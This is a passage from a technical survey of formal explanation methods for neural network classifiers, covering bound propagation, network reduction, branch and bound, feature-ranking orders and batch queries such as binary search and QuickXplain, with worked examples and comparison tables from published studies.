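3. Otherwise, compare each unit's stored bounds with its IBP bounds, and take the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound.
4. Remove the binary variable of every unit that these bounds show to be stable, and call the solver on the simplified problem.
5. Go back to the stored bounds before testing the next feature, because the IBP bounds are valid only for this one query.

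The explanation is the same one the solver would have found alone. IBP never frees a feature that the solver would have kept, and the tighter bounds hold throughout the freed range, so they cannot rule out a real counterexample.

IBP cannot settle every query on the two-unit network from the previous section, which has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and scores h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. Suppose the input is again (0.7, 0.2), but the algorithm tests x₁ first and lets it vary between 0 and 0.7. IBP puts h₁ in [0.2, 0.9] and h₂ in [0, 0.5], so the scores lie in [0.2, 1.4] and [−0.3, 0.9]. The paper prints [0.2, 1.0] and [−0.3, 0.5], which must be an error, since the first score is 1.4 at the actual input. The intervals overlap with either pair, so the algorithm passes the query to the solver. The exact margin between the scores is 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.2), which is zero for every x₁ up to 0.2, so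 x₁ stays fixed because the two classes tie there.

IBP still helps the solver a little. Fixing x₂ narrows the input of h₂ from [−0.5, 0.5] to [−0.2, 0.5]. The unit remains unstable and keeps its binary variable a, but the inequality y ≤ z + 0.5(1 − a) tightens to y ≤ z + 0.2(1 − a), so the solver has a smaller space to search.

Gomes and colleagues compared their method with the solver alone on 14 networks. The times below are totals over all the inputs explained. Digits and MNIST both contain images of handwritten digits, at 8 × 8 and 28 × 28 pixels respectively. The last column covers only the queries that IBP did not resolve.

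| Dataset (inputs explained) | Network | Solver alone | IBP, then solver | Binary variables removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (15) | 3 layers of 3 units | 0.92 s | 1.15 s | 32% |
| Sonar (21) | 6 layers of 8 | 16.5 s | 31.8 s | 52% |
| Sonar (21) | 8 layers of 12 | 161 s | 59 s | 48% |
| Digits (180) | 3 layers of 8 | 187 s | 189 s | 52% |
| Digits (180) | 6 layers of 12 | 3,505 s | 376 s | 67% |
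| MNIST (20) | 4 layers of 8 | 1,456 s | 2,444 s | 61% |
| MNIST (20) | 4 layers of 10 | 5,268 s | 2,900 s | 63% |
| MNIST (20) | 6 layers of 8 | 9,171 s | 2,513 s | 59% |

The combined method was slower than the solver alone on eight of the 14 networks, mostly the smallest ones, where the solver needs little time per query. It was 9.3 times as fast on the largest Digits network and 3.6 times as fast on the largest MNIST network. Gomes and colleagues do not report how many queries IBP resolved without the solver, so it is unclear how much of the speedup comes from avoiding solver calls and how much from simplifying them.

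Their solver times don't settle this either. For the largest MNIST network, they attribute only 0.13 of the combined method's 2,513 seconds to the solver, compared with 9,152 of 9,171 seconds when the solver works alone. The 20 images require 20 × 784 = 15,680 feature tests, so about 0.16 seconds per test goes to something else. The Python code that rewrites the solver's constraints for each test is a more likely cause than IBP's arithmetic, which takes only several thousand multiplications on a network this small and can hardly account for that time. The total also varies little between the three MNIST networks, as expected if most of it were a fixed amount of time per test.

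The reported solver time of 0.13 seconds is doubtful. IBP can prove that a feature is unnecessary but never that it is necessary, so every pixel in an explanation needs a solver call. Yet the reported solver time is 0.13 seconds for all three MNIST networks, or 6.5 milliseconds per image. On the other four datasets it is about 3 milliseconds per input, whether the input has 4 features or 64. This pattern would fit a timer that records one short call per input and misses the rest, so the total times are safer evidence.

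Rewriting the constraints without tightening the bounds helps much less. In *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025) compared the encoding with four inequalities per unit to an older one that uses an extra variable and logical implications. On networks with two layers and tens of units, the four-inequality encoding cut the time to build the constraints by up to 18%, but computing the explanations took about as long with either encoding.

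### Explaining a smaller network first

Bounds can also replace whole units. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues test features on a reduced network and restore more of the original only when a query requires it.

The reduction merges units in the same layer that behave alike over the freed range, for instance sigmoid units that all output nearly 1. To delete a unit whose output bound propagation places in [l, u], the program adds the interval w·[l, u] to the bias of each unit in the next layer that receives this output, where w is the weight of the connection. The intervals from several deleted units add up. The reduced network's scores are therefore intervals. A set of features is sufficient for the reduced network if, at every input in the freed range, the lower end of the predicted class's score interval is at least as high as the upper end of every other class's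 interval.

An explanation that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original. The true output of each deleted unit lies in the interval that replaces it, so the true scores lie in the reduced network's score intervals, and the predicted class still has the highest score. However, the explanation may not be minimal for the original network, even if it is minimal for the reduced one, because wide intervals alone can make a query fail on the reduced network. The explanation then keeps a feature that isn't needed for sufficiency on the original network.

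To find out which kind of failure occurred, the program runs the original network on the reduced network's counterexample. If the original decision also changes, the counterexample is genuine and the feature stays fixed. If not, the program restores some of the merged units and repeats the query. Refinement for a feature stops when a reduced network yields a proof, when the program finds a genuine counterexample, or when it has restored the full network and the query is the same as it would be without reduction.

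The four-unit network from the previous section illustrates all of these outcomes. Its margin is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − ReLU(x₁ + 2) + ReLU(x₃) − ReLU(x₃) + 0.75, the actual input is (0, 0, 0), and the radius is 1.

- **Feature 1.** While x₃ is fixed at 0, both copies of ReLU(x₃) output 0, so the program can delete them at no cost. An exact verifier finds a lowest margin of 0.75 on the remaining two units and frees the feature.
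- **Feature 2.** The same reduced network has a margin of −0.25 at x₂ = −1. The original network gives −0.25 at that input too, so the counterexample is genuine and the feature stays fixed.
- **Feature 3.** Each copy of ReLU(x₃) now ranges over [0, 1]. Deleting both adds [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] to the constant, and the lowest margin drops to −0.25. The original margin is 0.75 at every input in the range, so the counterexample is an artefact. With both copies restored, the verifier proves the query and frees the feature.

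The result is {2}, the minimal explanation, and half of the network was enough for two of the three queries.

In the experiments, the program started with 10% of the units and added 10% more at each refinement. It kept the current network size when it moved to the next feature, because later queries are harder and would probably fail on a smaller network. The method makes one more verifier call per refinement than the plain deletion algorithm, but most of its calls are faster. On a traffic-sign classifier, an average query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the units and 15.7 seconds with 90%.

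Bassan and colleagues measured how long a full run took and, separately, how large the explanation was when a time limit stopped the run early. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, and GTSRB contains images of traffic signs. Images in both datasets have 1,024 pixels, and each pixel's three colour values count as one feature.

| Dataset | Full run, original network | Full run, with reduction | Time limit | Pixels kept, original network | Pixels kept, with reduction |
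|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

The radii were small, at 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a single fixed reduction did worse than gradual refinement at every size tested. Within the time limit, the program kept 507 pixels in the explanation with 10% of the network's units, 286 with 50% and 373 with 90%. The verifier ran quickly on the smallest network but could prove too little to remove many pixels, and it ran too slowly on the largest to check them all.

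The MNIST and GTSRB networks in the table use sigmoid units, and the advantage for ReLU networks is less consistent. On a ReLU network for MNIST with a limit of 20 seconds, reduction lowered the number of pixels only from 440 to 380. On three CIFAR-10 networks from one benchmark family, the relative saving did not grow with network size. Reduction saved 29% of the time on the small network, 25% on the medium one and 29% on the large one. On a text classifier with few nonlinear units, it cut the time only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds.

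Bassan and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns the same minimal explanation as the plain deletion algorithm, assuming that the verifier decides the query once the full network is restored. But they also note that verifiers often enclose the output approximately to save time, and that exact solutions are available when the network is piecewise linear. Sigmoid networks are not piecewise linear. The explanations in the table are provably sufficient, but some may not be minimal.

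### Splitting a query into easier parts

When a bound fails, another option is to divide the freed range and bound each part separately. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) halves the ranges of up to three randomly chosen input features and gives each resulting part (at most eight) to the solver. The explanation remains minimal because the decision holds over the whole range exactly when it holds in every part. Narrower input ranges stabilise some units, which removes binary variables.

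Halving three features cut the total time on networks with four hidden layers of 16 units from 6,156 to 3,867 seconds on a credit dataset and from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds on a heart-disease dataset. On a car dataset, the time rose from 387 to 460 seconds because halving removed no binary variables there. On networks with two hidden layers, halving increased the total time for every dataset.

Splitting another feature in half doubles the number of parts, so the method can't handle images with hundreds of free pixels. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives this as the reason to split on hidden units instead. An unstable ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so fixing the sign of its input removes the need to approximate it. Branch and bound repeats this step as needed. De Palma and colleagues describe the procedure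 as follows.

1. Start a list of open parts with the whole query.
2. Take a part from the list and search for a counterexample. If one turns up, stop and return it.
3. Compute a lower bound on the margin over this part. If it is positive, the part is proved.
4. If it isn't, choose an unstable ReLU with input z and add two new parts to the list, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0.
5. Return to step 2 until the list is empty. The decision then holds over the whole range.

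The search for counterexamples in step 2 evaluates the network at concrete inputs. De Palma and colleagues' verifier first runs an optimiser for ten steps from a random point in the freed range, following the gradient to reduce the margin. Later, it repeatedly runs a slower optimiser for 500 steps and also tries points obtained from the bound calculations. Any input that changes the decision settles the query at once, even if most parts are still open.

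With a constant of 0.4 instead of 0.75 in the four-unit network, α-CROWN's best bound was −0.1, so it could not free feature 3. Branch and bound can free it by splitting on the first copy of ReLU(x₃), which gives one part with x₃ ≥ 0 and one with x₃ < 0. If the verifier recomputes the intervals of the hidden units after the split, the second copy is also stable in both parts. The two copies then cancel and the bound is 0.4 in each part, which proves the query with a single split.

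De Palma and colleagues compute these intervals only once, before any split. This reduces the computation for each part but can require more splits. In the example, the second copy would keep its old interval [−1, 1] and its upper line (x₃ + 1)/2. For x₃ ≥ 0, the bound would be x₃ − (x₃ + 1)/2 + 0.4, which is still −0.1 at x₃ = 0. The part with x₃ < 0 has the same problem near zero. The verifier would have to split on the second copy too, producing four parts instead of two.

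Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because the splitting must end. Once every unstable unit has a known sign in a part of the input region, the network is linear there, and a linear program finds the exact lowest margin. But if s units require splitting, there may be 2ˢ parts, as *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. With 40 such units and one millisecond per part, the worst case would take about 35 years.

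Good bounds usually keep the number far lower because they close many parts before all the units are split. On a small classifier for breast-cancer records, De Palma and colleagues' verifier proved a query with six of nine features free after two splits. The choice of unit also affects the number. In a toy network in *Learning to Split* (2025), splitting on one unit immediately rules out every counterexample on one side. Splitting on another shows only which of two inputs is larger, and the search has to continue on both sides.

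De Palma and colleagues also call a mixed-integer solver within branch and bound. On very small networks, they call it before any split if the propagated bounds fail, much as Gomes and colleagues do. On harder networks, they call it on a part only once that part has no unstable units left. They bound up to 2,000 parts at once on a GPU.

Even so, they set a time limit of 60 or 300 seconds per query, depending on the benchmark. The limit changes only step 4, where the verifier now returns "unknown" instead of splitting further if time has run out and the bound is still not positive. This makes the verifier incomplete, although its proofs and counterexamples remain valid.

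### What remains valid after an early stop

The set S in the deletion algorithm is sufficient after every query, so a user can interrupt any of these methods between two queries and still have an explanation. The methods differ in how much is known about the features in S. In Gomes and colleagues' method, every tested feature still in S has a counterexample showing that it can't be dropped. If the program has tested 300 of 784 pixels and kept 100 of them, S contains 584 pixels. Dropping any one of those 100 from S would break the guarantee, so only the 484 untested pixels might be superfluous.

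A run on reduced networks reaches a short explanation sooner, as shown by the explanation sizes under a time limit. But if the run stops early, some features may remain in S only because their queries failed on a coarse network. To establish that a feature is necessary, the program must find a counterexample that also changes the original network's decision.

If branch and bound stops in the middle of a query, the lowest bound over all the current parts is still a valid lower bound on the margin, and often a better one than before the first split. But as long as one part remains open, that bound is not positive and the feature must stay fixed, even if the verifier has proved all the others. The finished splits are useful mainly as a starting point for the next query.

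If the deletion algorithm continues after such an "unknown", the final set is sufficient but may not be minimal. The same is true if the solver in Gomes and colleagues' method or FAME's final exact step has a time limit.

On large networks, the verifier can fail to show that any feature in the explanation is necessary. De Palma and colleagues ran the usual deletion procedure with 60 seconds per query on two convolutional networks, one with about 25,000 ReLUs and one with about 230,000. Explaining an image took between 45 minutes and seven hours on average, depending on the network and dataset. The verifier found no counterexamples, so none of the features in the explanations were known to be necessary. For MNIST, the explanations contained an average of 248 pixels on the smaller network and 452 on the larger one.

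## The order in which features are tested

An input can have many minimal explanations, and the deletion algorithm returns only one of them, even with an exact solver and unlimited time. The order in which it tests the features determines which one. In the linear example with three features, testing feature 1 first led to {2, 3}, and testing features 2 and 3 first led to {1}.

Every minimal explanation results from some testing order. If the algorithm first tests the features outside a minimal explanation M, it frees them all, because M is sufficient. It then keeps every feature in M, because M is minimal. Some order therefore produces a minimum explanation in a single pass, but finding that order is essentially the same problem as finding the explanation.

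### Why unimportant features go first

Each freed feature reduces the margin, so the algorithm can free the most features by starting with those that reduce it least. This rule is optimal for a linear model with two classes. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) proves the equivalent result for linear classifiers that may also decline to decide. Fixing the features with the largest effects first, until the decision is guaranteed, gives an explanation of minimum size.

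With more than two classes, sorting the features is not enough to find the largest set that can be freed, even for linear functions, because freeing a feature may reduce the margin over one competing class slightly and the margin over another a lot. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that finding this set is then NP-hard.

In a neural network, the effect of freeing a feature also depends on which other features are already free. Refaeli (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, describes the search for provably minimal explanations as intractable for general networks and easier for additive ones, which process each feature separately and add up the results. For general networks, researchers rely on heuristics. The methods below score each feature before the first query and sort the features by score.

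### Ranking rules

VeriX measures how the network reacts when a single feature changes.

1. Run the network on the actual input and record its confidence in the predicted class.
2. For each feature, set its value to 0 ("deletion") or to the maximum value minus its actual value ("reversal"), leave the others unchanged, and run the network again.
3. Subtract the new confidence from the original one. The difference is the feature's sensitivity.
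4. Test the features from the least to the most sensitive.

Ranking the pixels of a 784-pixel image takes only 785 runs of the network, one on the original image and one for each changed pixel. Wu and colleagues used deletion, which sets a pixel to 0, for traffic signs. For handwritten digits they used reversal, which replaces a value x with 1 − x, because most of a digit image is black and deleting a black pixel changes nothing. Reversal similarly doesn't change a mid-grey pixel with a value of 0.5.

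The sensitivity does not depend on the radius ε, although the explanation does. A pixel whose value may change by 0.01 is scored on a change in only one direction, which can be fifty times as large. Wu, Li and colleagues replaced this rule in VeriX+, the successor to VeriX (*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, 2026).

1. For each feature, let its value range from ε below to ε above its actual value, within the limits of valid inputs, and fix all the others.
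2. Compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score over this range, using IBP or CROWN.
3. Test the features in descending order of this bound.

When a feature has a high lower bound on the predicted class's score, changing that feature alone can hardly lower the score, so the feature is probably unnecessary. The computation also yields upper bounds and bounds on the other classes, but Wu, Li and colleagues found by experiment that this lower bound alone gave the best ranking.

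FaVeX, De Palma and colleagues' system, follows the same steps but ranks the features by the lower bound on the margin, which it computes with IBP or α-CROWN. They argue that this matches the verifier's task more closely, because the decision depends on the gap between the class scores. A feature that lowers the predicted class's score leaves that gap unchanged if it lowers the competing scores equally.

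The four-unit network from the section on propagated bounds has such a feature. Its predicted class has the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₃) + 0.75, and the competing class has ReLU(x₁ + 2) + ReLU(x₃). All input features are 0 and the radius is 1. Only feature 2 can change the decision, so it should be tested last.

| Value with only this feature free | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
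| Predicted class's score, IBP lower bound | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Margin, IBP lower bound | −1.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Margin, α-CROWN lower bound | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| True lowest margin | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The VeriX+ rule ranks features 1 and 2 equally. Tighter bounds would not break the tie, because each feature really can lower the predicted class's score to 1.75. Ranking by the margin with α-CROWN gives the order 1, 3, 2, which puts the decisive feature, 2, last. With IBP, the margin rule puts feature 1 last, although that feature has no effect on the margin. An exact verifier returns {2} for every order here, because this input has only one minimal explanation, but on a larger network such mistakes can make the explanation longer.

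Both bound-based rules take one bound computation per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image. These computations are independent, so both groups run many of them in parallel. They are also among the easiest bound computations in the procedure, because few hidden units are unstable when only one feature is free. The bounds serve only to sort the features, so an error in one cannot invalidate the explanation.

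### Early comparisons

Wu and colleagues compared the VeriX order with random ones. On MNIST, with a radius of 5% of the pixel range, explanations averaged 181 pixels with the VeriX order and 294 with a random order. They also tried 100 random orders on each of the first ten test images, and the VeriX order almost always gave a smaller explanation. On traffic signs, with a radius of 0.5%, the advantage was much smaller, at 357 pixels against 384.

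The order also matters with an incomplete verifier. With DeepPoly in place of the exact solver, the MNIST explanations averaged 331 pixels with the VeriX order and 467 with a random one.

Wu, Li and colleagues then compared the VeriX order with their own on the first 100 test images of each dataset. They left out images for which no change within the radius could alter the decision. The radius was 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other image datasets. TaxiNet contains pictures from a camera on an aircraft's wing, which a network uses to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre of the taxiway.

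| Network | VeriX order | VeriX+ order |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 | 180 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 | 101 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529 | 334 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569 | 356 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 | 466 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 | 554 |
| TaxiNet, transformer | 150 | 91 |

The new order shortened the explanations by 17% to 39% on every dataset except MNIST, where the reduction was about 4% to 5%. In an earlier version of the same paper, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) speculate that the VeriX explanations for MNIST were already close to the minimum.

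Part of the gain on colour images may arise because the VeriX order works poorly on them. In another experiment, Wu, Li and colleagues compared their system with an earlier method that uses essentially the VeriX order. On the convolutional GTSRB network, that method's explanations averaged 479 pixels. A different procedure that took the pixels in sequence averaged 465, and the same procedure with the VeriX+ order averaged 275. The first two figures come from different search procedures, so the gap between them is hard to interpret, but the VeriX order shows no clear benefit. Deletion is a plausible reason, because it can only darken a pixel, whereas most pixels in a colour photograph can also become brighter within the radius.

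A better order does not always save time. When the program tested one feature at a time, the VeriX+ order shortened the average run on four of the six MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 networks but lengthened it on the other two, from 1,313 to 1,431 seconds for the convolutional GTSRB network and from 1,034 to 1,153 seconds for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network. The number of features to test is the same in any order, but an order that frees more features leads to wider ranges, which make later queries harder.

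### FaVeX's comparison of four orders

De Palma and colleagues ran the most complete comparison, using the same search algorithm and verifier and changing only the order. For two small networks, with two hidden layers of 10 or 50 units each, they averaged the results over the first 100 test images. The convolutional networks take far longer to explain, so the averages cover only the first ten images for the network with 25,000 ReLUs and the first three for the one with 230,000.

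| Network | Dataset, radius | VeriX | VeriX+ | Margin, IBP | Margin, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10 units | MNIST, 0.1 | 91 | 72 | 71 | 80 |
| 2 × 10 units | GTSRB, 0.05 | 737 | 357 | 356 | 352 |
| 2 × 50 units | MNIST, 0.2 | 94 | 77 | 83 | 102 |
| 2 × 50 units | GTSRB, 0.1 | 852 | 290 | 287 | 287 |
| 2 × 50 units | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 311 | 223 | 221 | 204 |
| 25,000 ReLUs | MNIST, 0.25 | 283 | 247 | 255 | 290 |
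| 25,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 766 | 469 | 466 | 462 |
| 230,000 ReLUs | MNIST, 0.25 | 547 | 429 | 457 | 552 |
| 230,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 945 | 736 | 729 | 733 |

For the convolutional networks, the sizes include features on which the verifier reached no answer within its time limit.

The largest difference is between the VeriX order and the VeriX+ order. On GTSRB, explanations are between two and three times as long with the VeriX order as with the VeriX+ order. The VeriX+ order also shortens the MNIST explanations by 13% to 22%, so on these networks the VeriX explanations were not close to the minimum.

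Ranking by the margin instead of the predicted class's score makes much less difference. On GTSRB and CIFAR-10, the margin rule with IBP gives shorter explanations than VeriX+ in every case, but by at most 1%. On MNIST, its explanations are 3% to 7% longer on three of the four networks. These results give little support to the argument for the margin, although it is sound in principle.

Tighter bounds do not reliably improve the order either. α-CROWN's best result is on the 2 × 50 network for CIFAR-10, where explanations are 8% shorter than with VeriX+. On all four MNIST networks, its explanations are 13% to 24% longer than with IBP, and on three of them they are also longer than with the VeriX order, which uses no bounds. The results for the largest network come from only three images, but the pattern on MNIST is the same for the small networks, where the averages cover 100 images.

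The order also affects how many features the verifier can show are relevant. On CIFAR-10, explanations for the network with 25,000 ReLUs had 462 features when α-CROWN set the order and 466 when IBP did. The verifier found counterexamples for 210 features with α-CROWN and 251 with IBP, so the slightly shorter explanations contained more undecided features.

### Why tighter bounds do not reliably help

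One reason is that a ranking, unlike a proof, depends only on the order of the bounds. If IBP underestimates every feature's margin by about the same amount, it still produces the right order. Another reason is that with only one feature free, IBP can introduce less error than in a typical query, so α-CROWN has less to improve.

Small errors in the bounds can still matter. Wu, Li and colleagues used two software packages and report that the one with the tighter IBP bounds led to smaller explanations for fully connected networks.

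A more basic problem is that the score describes a feature on its own, while the algorithm frees it together with others. Boumazouza and colleagues state the difficulty as a formal proposition: two features may each be irrelevant individually and yet be critical jointly. Even exact scores can then produce a bad order. Suppose that all three features of a network are 0, the radius is 1, and the margin is

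m = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1) − 0.1·(x₂ + x₃)

If only feature 1 is free, both ReLUs output 0 and the lowest margin is 0.5. If only feature 2 or only feature 3 is free, the lowest margin is 0.4. Feature 1 therefore seems the least important, so the algorithm tests it first and frees it. But when x₁ and x₂ both equal 1, the first ReLU outputs 1 and the margin drops to −0.6, so feature 2 stays fixed. Feature 3 stays fixed for the same reason, and the explanation is {2, 3}. If the algorithm had tested features 2 and 3 first, it would have freed both, with a lowest margin of 0.3, and found the minimum explanation {1}.

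IBP gives the exact values of 0.5 and 0.4 in this example, so a better bound could not have improved the order. The scores don't reflect that feature 1 becomes harder to free once other features are free.

This may also explain why IBP can produce a better order than α-CROWN. An IBP bound is low for a feature that strongly affects many hidden units, even if those effects cancel in the margin. The cancellation may depend on which units are active, which can change as more features become free. In such cases, the looser IBP bound is a better guide to how much the feature will affect the margin later. De Palma and colleagues do not test this explanation, and it does not account for why the effect appears on MNIST but not on the colour images.

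A score that takes other features into account does not necessarily give smaller explanations. Bassan and colleagues ranked MNIST pixels by their Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The explanations averaged 176 pixels, compared with 153 for the VeriX sensitivity order and 231 when the program tested the pixels in sequence. The sizes varied widely, with standard deviations of 136 to 161 pixels. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the sort, since one passage puts the least sensitive features first and another describes both the sensitivity and Shapley orders as descending. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Shapley values themselves.

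None of these comparisons includes the minimum explanation, so they show which order is better on a given network but not how much shorter the explanations could be.

### The circularity objection

Boumazouza and colleagues object that the approach is circular. Finding a good order requires already knowing which features are important, but the explanation is supposed to reveal this.

Wu and colleagues prove that the result is sufficient whatever order the features are tested in, and also minimal if the verifier is complete. The 737-feature explanations on GTSRB therefore carry the same guarantee as those with 352 features. A poor order makes an explanation longer, and sometimes slower to compute, but never unsound, so the ranking can start from a rough guess about importance, which the verifier then checks.

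The objection is stronger when people draw conclusions from the content or size of an explanation. On GTSRB, De Palma and colleagues infer that the 2 × 50 network is more robust than the 2 × 10 one because its explanations are shorter, even though the radius is twice as large. From the 2 × 10 network to the 2 × 50 one, the average falls from 357 to 290 features with the VeriX+ order but rises from 737 to 852 with the VeriX order, so the VeriX results would not support that inference. Wu, Li and colleagues use explanation size to detect inputs unlike the training data, and those sizes are also comparable only if the same ranking rule produced them.

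Boumazouza and colleagues' method, FAME, frees features in batches without a fixed order and recomputes their costs after each round. But it can finish by testing the remaining features with an exact solver. Boumazouza and colleagues call a good order crucial for that step and use the one from VeriX+.

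## Testing many features in one query

A good traversal order puts the unnecessary features first, so the deletion algorithm begins with a long run of successful queries, each of which frees one more feature. Suppose the first 300 queries all succeed. The last one proves that the decision holds with all 300 features free, so the other 299 proofs are redundant. If the length of the run were known in advance, the algorithm could make only the last query.

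### Binary search along a fixed order

VeriX+ uses binary search to find the end of each run. Wu, Li and colleagues apply the following procedure to the list of all features in traversal order.

1. Split the list in two. If the number of features is odd, the first half gets the extra one.
2. Ask the verifier whether the decision still holds when the whole first half is free, along with everything freed earlier.
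3. If it does, free the first half and ask the same about the second half. Free that half too if the query succeeds, and otherwise apply the procedure to it.
4. If the query in step 2 fails, free nothing yet. Apply the procedure to the first half and then to the second.

If a query about a single feature fails, that feature stays fixed.

With a complete verifier, testing in batches returns the same explanation as testing the features one by one in the same order. By the time the procedure reaches a batch, it has settled every earlier feature. If the batch succeeds, one-by-one testing would also free each of its features, because each smaller query covers only part of the range that the batch query has proved safe. If the batch fails, the procedure decides nothing and tries a smaller one. It fixes a feature only after a query about that feature alone fails, with the same features already free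 as in one-by-one testing.

The number of queries depends on how many features must stay fixed and where they are in the order. For 16 features, the counts are as follows.

| Features that must stay fixed | One by one | Binary search |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 2 |
| only the last | 16 | 8 |
| only the first | 16 | 11 |
| the last four | 16 | 9 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 13 | 16 | 23 |
| all | 16 | 23 |

If only the last feature must stay fixed, the query for features 1 to 8 passes and the query for features 9 to 16 fails. The procedure then makes two more queries for the last eight features, two for the last four and two for the last two. Four of these eight queries are identical, since each tests whether all 16 features can be free at once, so a program that stored its answers would need five.

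If every feature must stay fixed, the batch queries add to the total without saving any. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu, Li and colleagues prove that k(m), the number of queries for m features, then satisfies k(2m) = 2k(m) + 1, because the failed query about the first half is added to the queries for each half. Starting from k(2) = 2, this gives 5, 11 and 23 queries for 4, 8 and 16 features, or 1.5m − 1 whenever m is a power of two. With the corresponding rule for odd numbers, the total for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image is 1,295.

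In the fifth row of the table, four badly placed features can need as many queries as sixteen. If the necessary features were scattered at random along a long order, binary search would need fewer queries than one-by-one testing only if they made up less than about a fifth of all features. In a good order they are concentrated at the end, and this limit is much higher. Batching therefore reduces the number of queries when explanations are small or the order is good, and a better order can save time as well as shorten the explanation.

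### QuickXplain

VeriX+'s other way of testing batches is based on an older divide-and-conquer method. Junker (2004) developed it in *QUICKXPLAIN* for sets of constraints that cannot all hold together, to show users the most important constraints behind the conflict. In *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, Rodler (2020) describes its general task as finding an irreducible subset with a monotone property. A minimal explanation is such a subset, since adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient.

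Huang and Marques-Silva adapted QuickXplain to neural networks. Their version first tests whether all features can be free at once. If not, it splits the list and reduces the second half while the first stays fixed. It then reduces the first half, keeping fixed only the features of the second half that proved necessary. With a complete verifier, it gives the same result as testing the features one by one from the end of the list to the front. The two left the algorithm out of their experiments because their networks had only five inputs and initial tests suggested it would take more queries than one-by-one testing.

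The version in VeriX+ can change the order as it runs. It splits the list of features in half and tests the first half. If that fails, it tests the second half with the first half fixed. If either half passes, it frees that half and continues with the other. If both fail, it processes the first half and then the second.

The three-feature network from the previous section shows how this can help. Its margin is 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1) − 0.1·(x₂ + x₃), all features are 0 and the radius is 1. In the order 1, 2, 3, one-by-one testing returns {2, 3}, although {1} is also an explanation. QuickXplain makes these queries with an exact verifier:

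| Query | Features free in the query | Lowest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | −0.6 | first half fails |
| 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 is freed |
| 3 | 3, 1 | −0.6 | 1 fails |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 0.3 | 2 is freed |
| 5 | 3, 2, 1 | −1.7 | 1 stays fixed |

QuickXplain finds {1}, the minimum explanation, because it frees feature 3 before deciding whether to free feature 1. Binary search takes four queries on the same network and returns {2, 3}, the same explanation as one-by-one testing. With a complete verifier, QuickXplain's fifth query is unnecessary because query 3 has already shown that features 1 and 3 cannot both be free.

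Changing the order can also make an explanation longer. Take a linear model with a margin of 0.5 and six features that can lower it by 0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.19. One-by-one testing frees features 1, 2, 4 and 5. With QuickXplain, the first three features fail when tested together, but the last three pass and are freed, which leaves a margin of 0.01. No other feature can then be freed, so the explanation has three features instead of two.

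For m features, VeriX+'s version needs as few as ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 queries when every feature can be free, and as many as 2(m − 1) when none can. For 16 features, the range is 5 to 30. It needs fewer queries than binary search when only the last feature must stay fixed, but more when all of them must.

On six image networks, Wu, Li and colleagues' QuickXplain averaged between 211 and 985 verifier calls per image, 24% to 33% fewer than the method they attribute to Huang and Marques-Silva, run with the same traversal order. That baseline is probably not the algorithm that Huang and Marques-Silva published. The published pseudocode makes 2m − 1 calls when every feature must stay fixed, only one more than VeriX+. On the colour images, the measured gap is about one call per pixel in the explanation, the number needed to test each of those pixels a second time. The two methods also have identical average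 explanation sizes on all six networks, although the published algorithm works through the list in a fixed order. The comparison therefore shows that skipping repeated tests saves calls, but it doesn't show how the two published algorithms compare.

Another earlier method, the dichotomic search of Izza and colleagues, starts a new binary search after each feature it keeps. In the same comparison, its average ranged from 557 to 5,219 calls across the six networks, and on five of them it made more calls than one-by-one testing would need.

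### Comparing with the likeliest classes first

With an exact solver, one sufficiency query can require several searches. For a classifier with ten classes, VeriX+ calls the solver once for each of the nine other classes to check whether that class can score higher than the predicted one. The query fails as soon as one search finds a counterexample, and succeeds only if all nine find none.

The order of the nine searches therefore affects how quickly a failing query ends. VeriX+ sorts the competing classes by their scores on the actual input and starts with the highest, a step that Wu, Li and colleagues call confidence ranking. If only one class can overtake the predicted one, a random order takes five searches on average to reach it, while an ideal ranking takes one. In one image of a 2, turning central pixels from black to white can change the prediction to 8, so 8 is worth trying early.

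Successful queries still need all nine searches, so the ranking should help most when many features stay fixed. The measurements fit this. When features were tested one by one in the VeriX order, the ranking cut the average time by 9% and 12% on the two MNIST networks, where explanations contained less than a quarter of the pixels. It cut the average time by 18% to 36% on the four colour-image networks, where explanations contained more than half of the pixels.

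Bound propagation has less to gain from the ranking, because it can bound all nine score differences in a single calculation.

### Measured times and sizes

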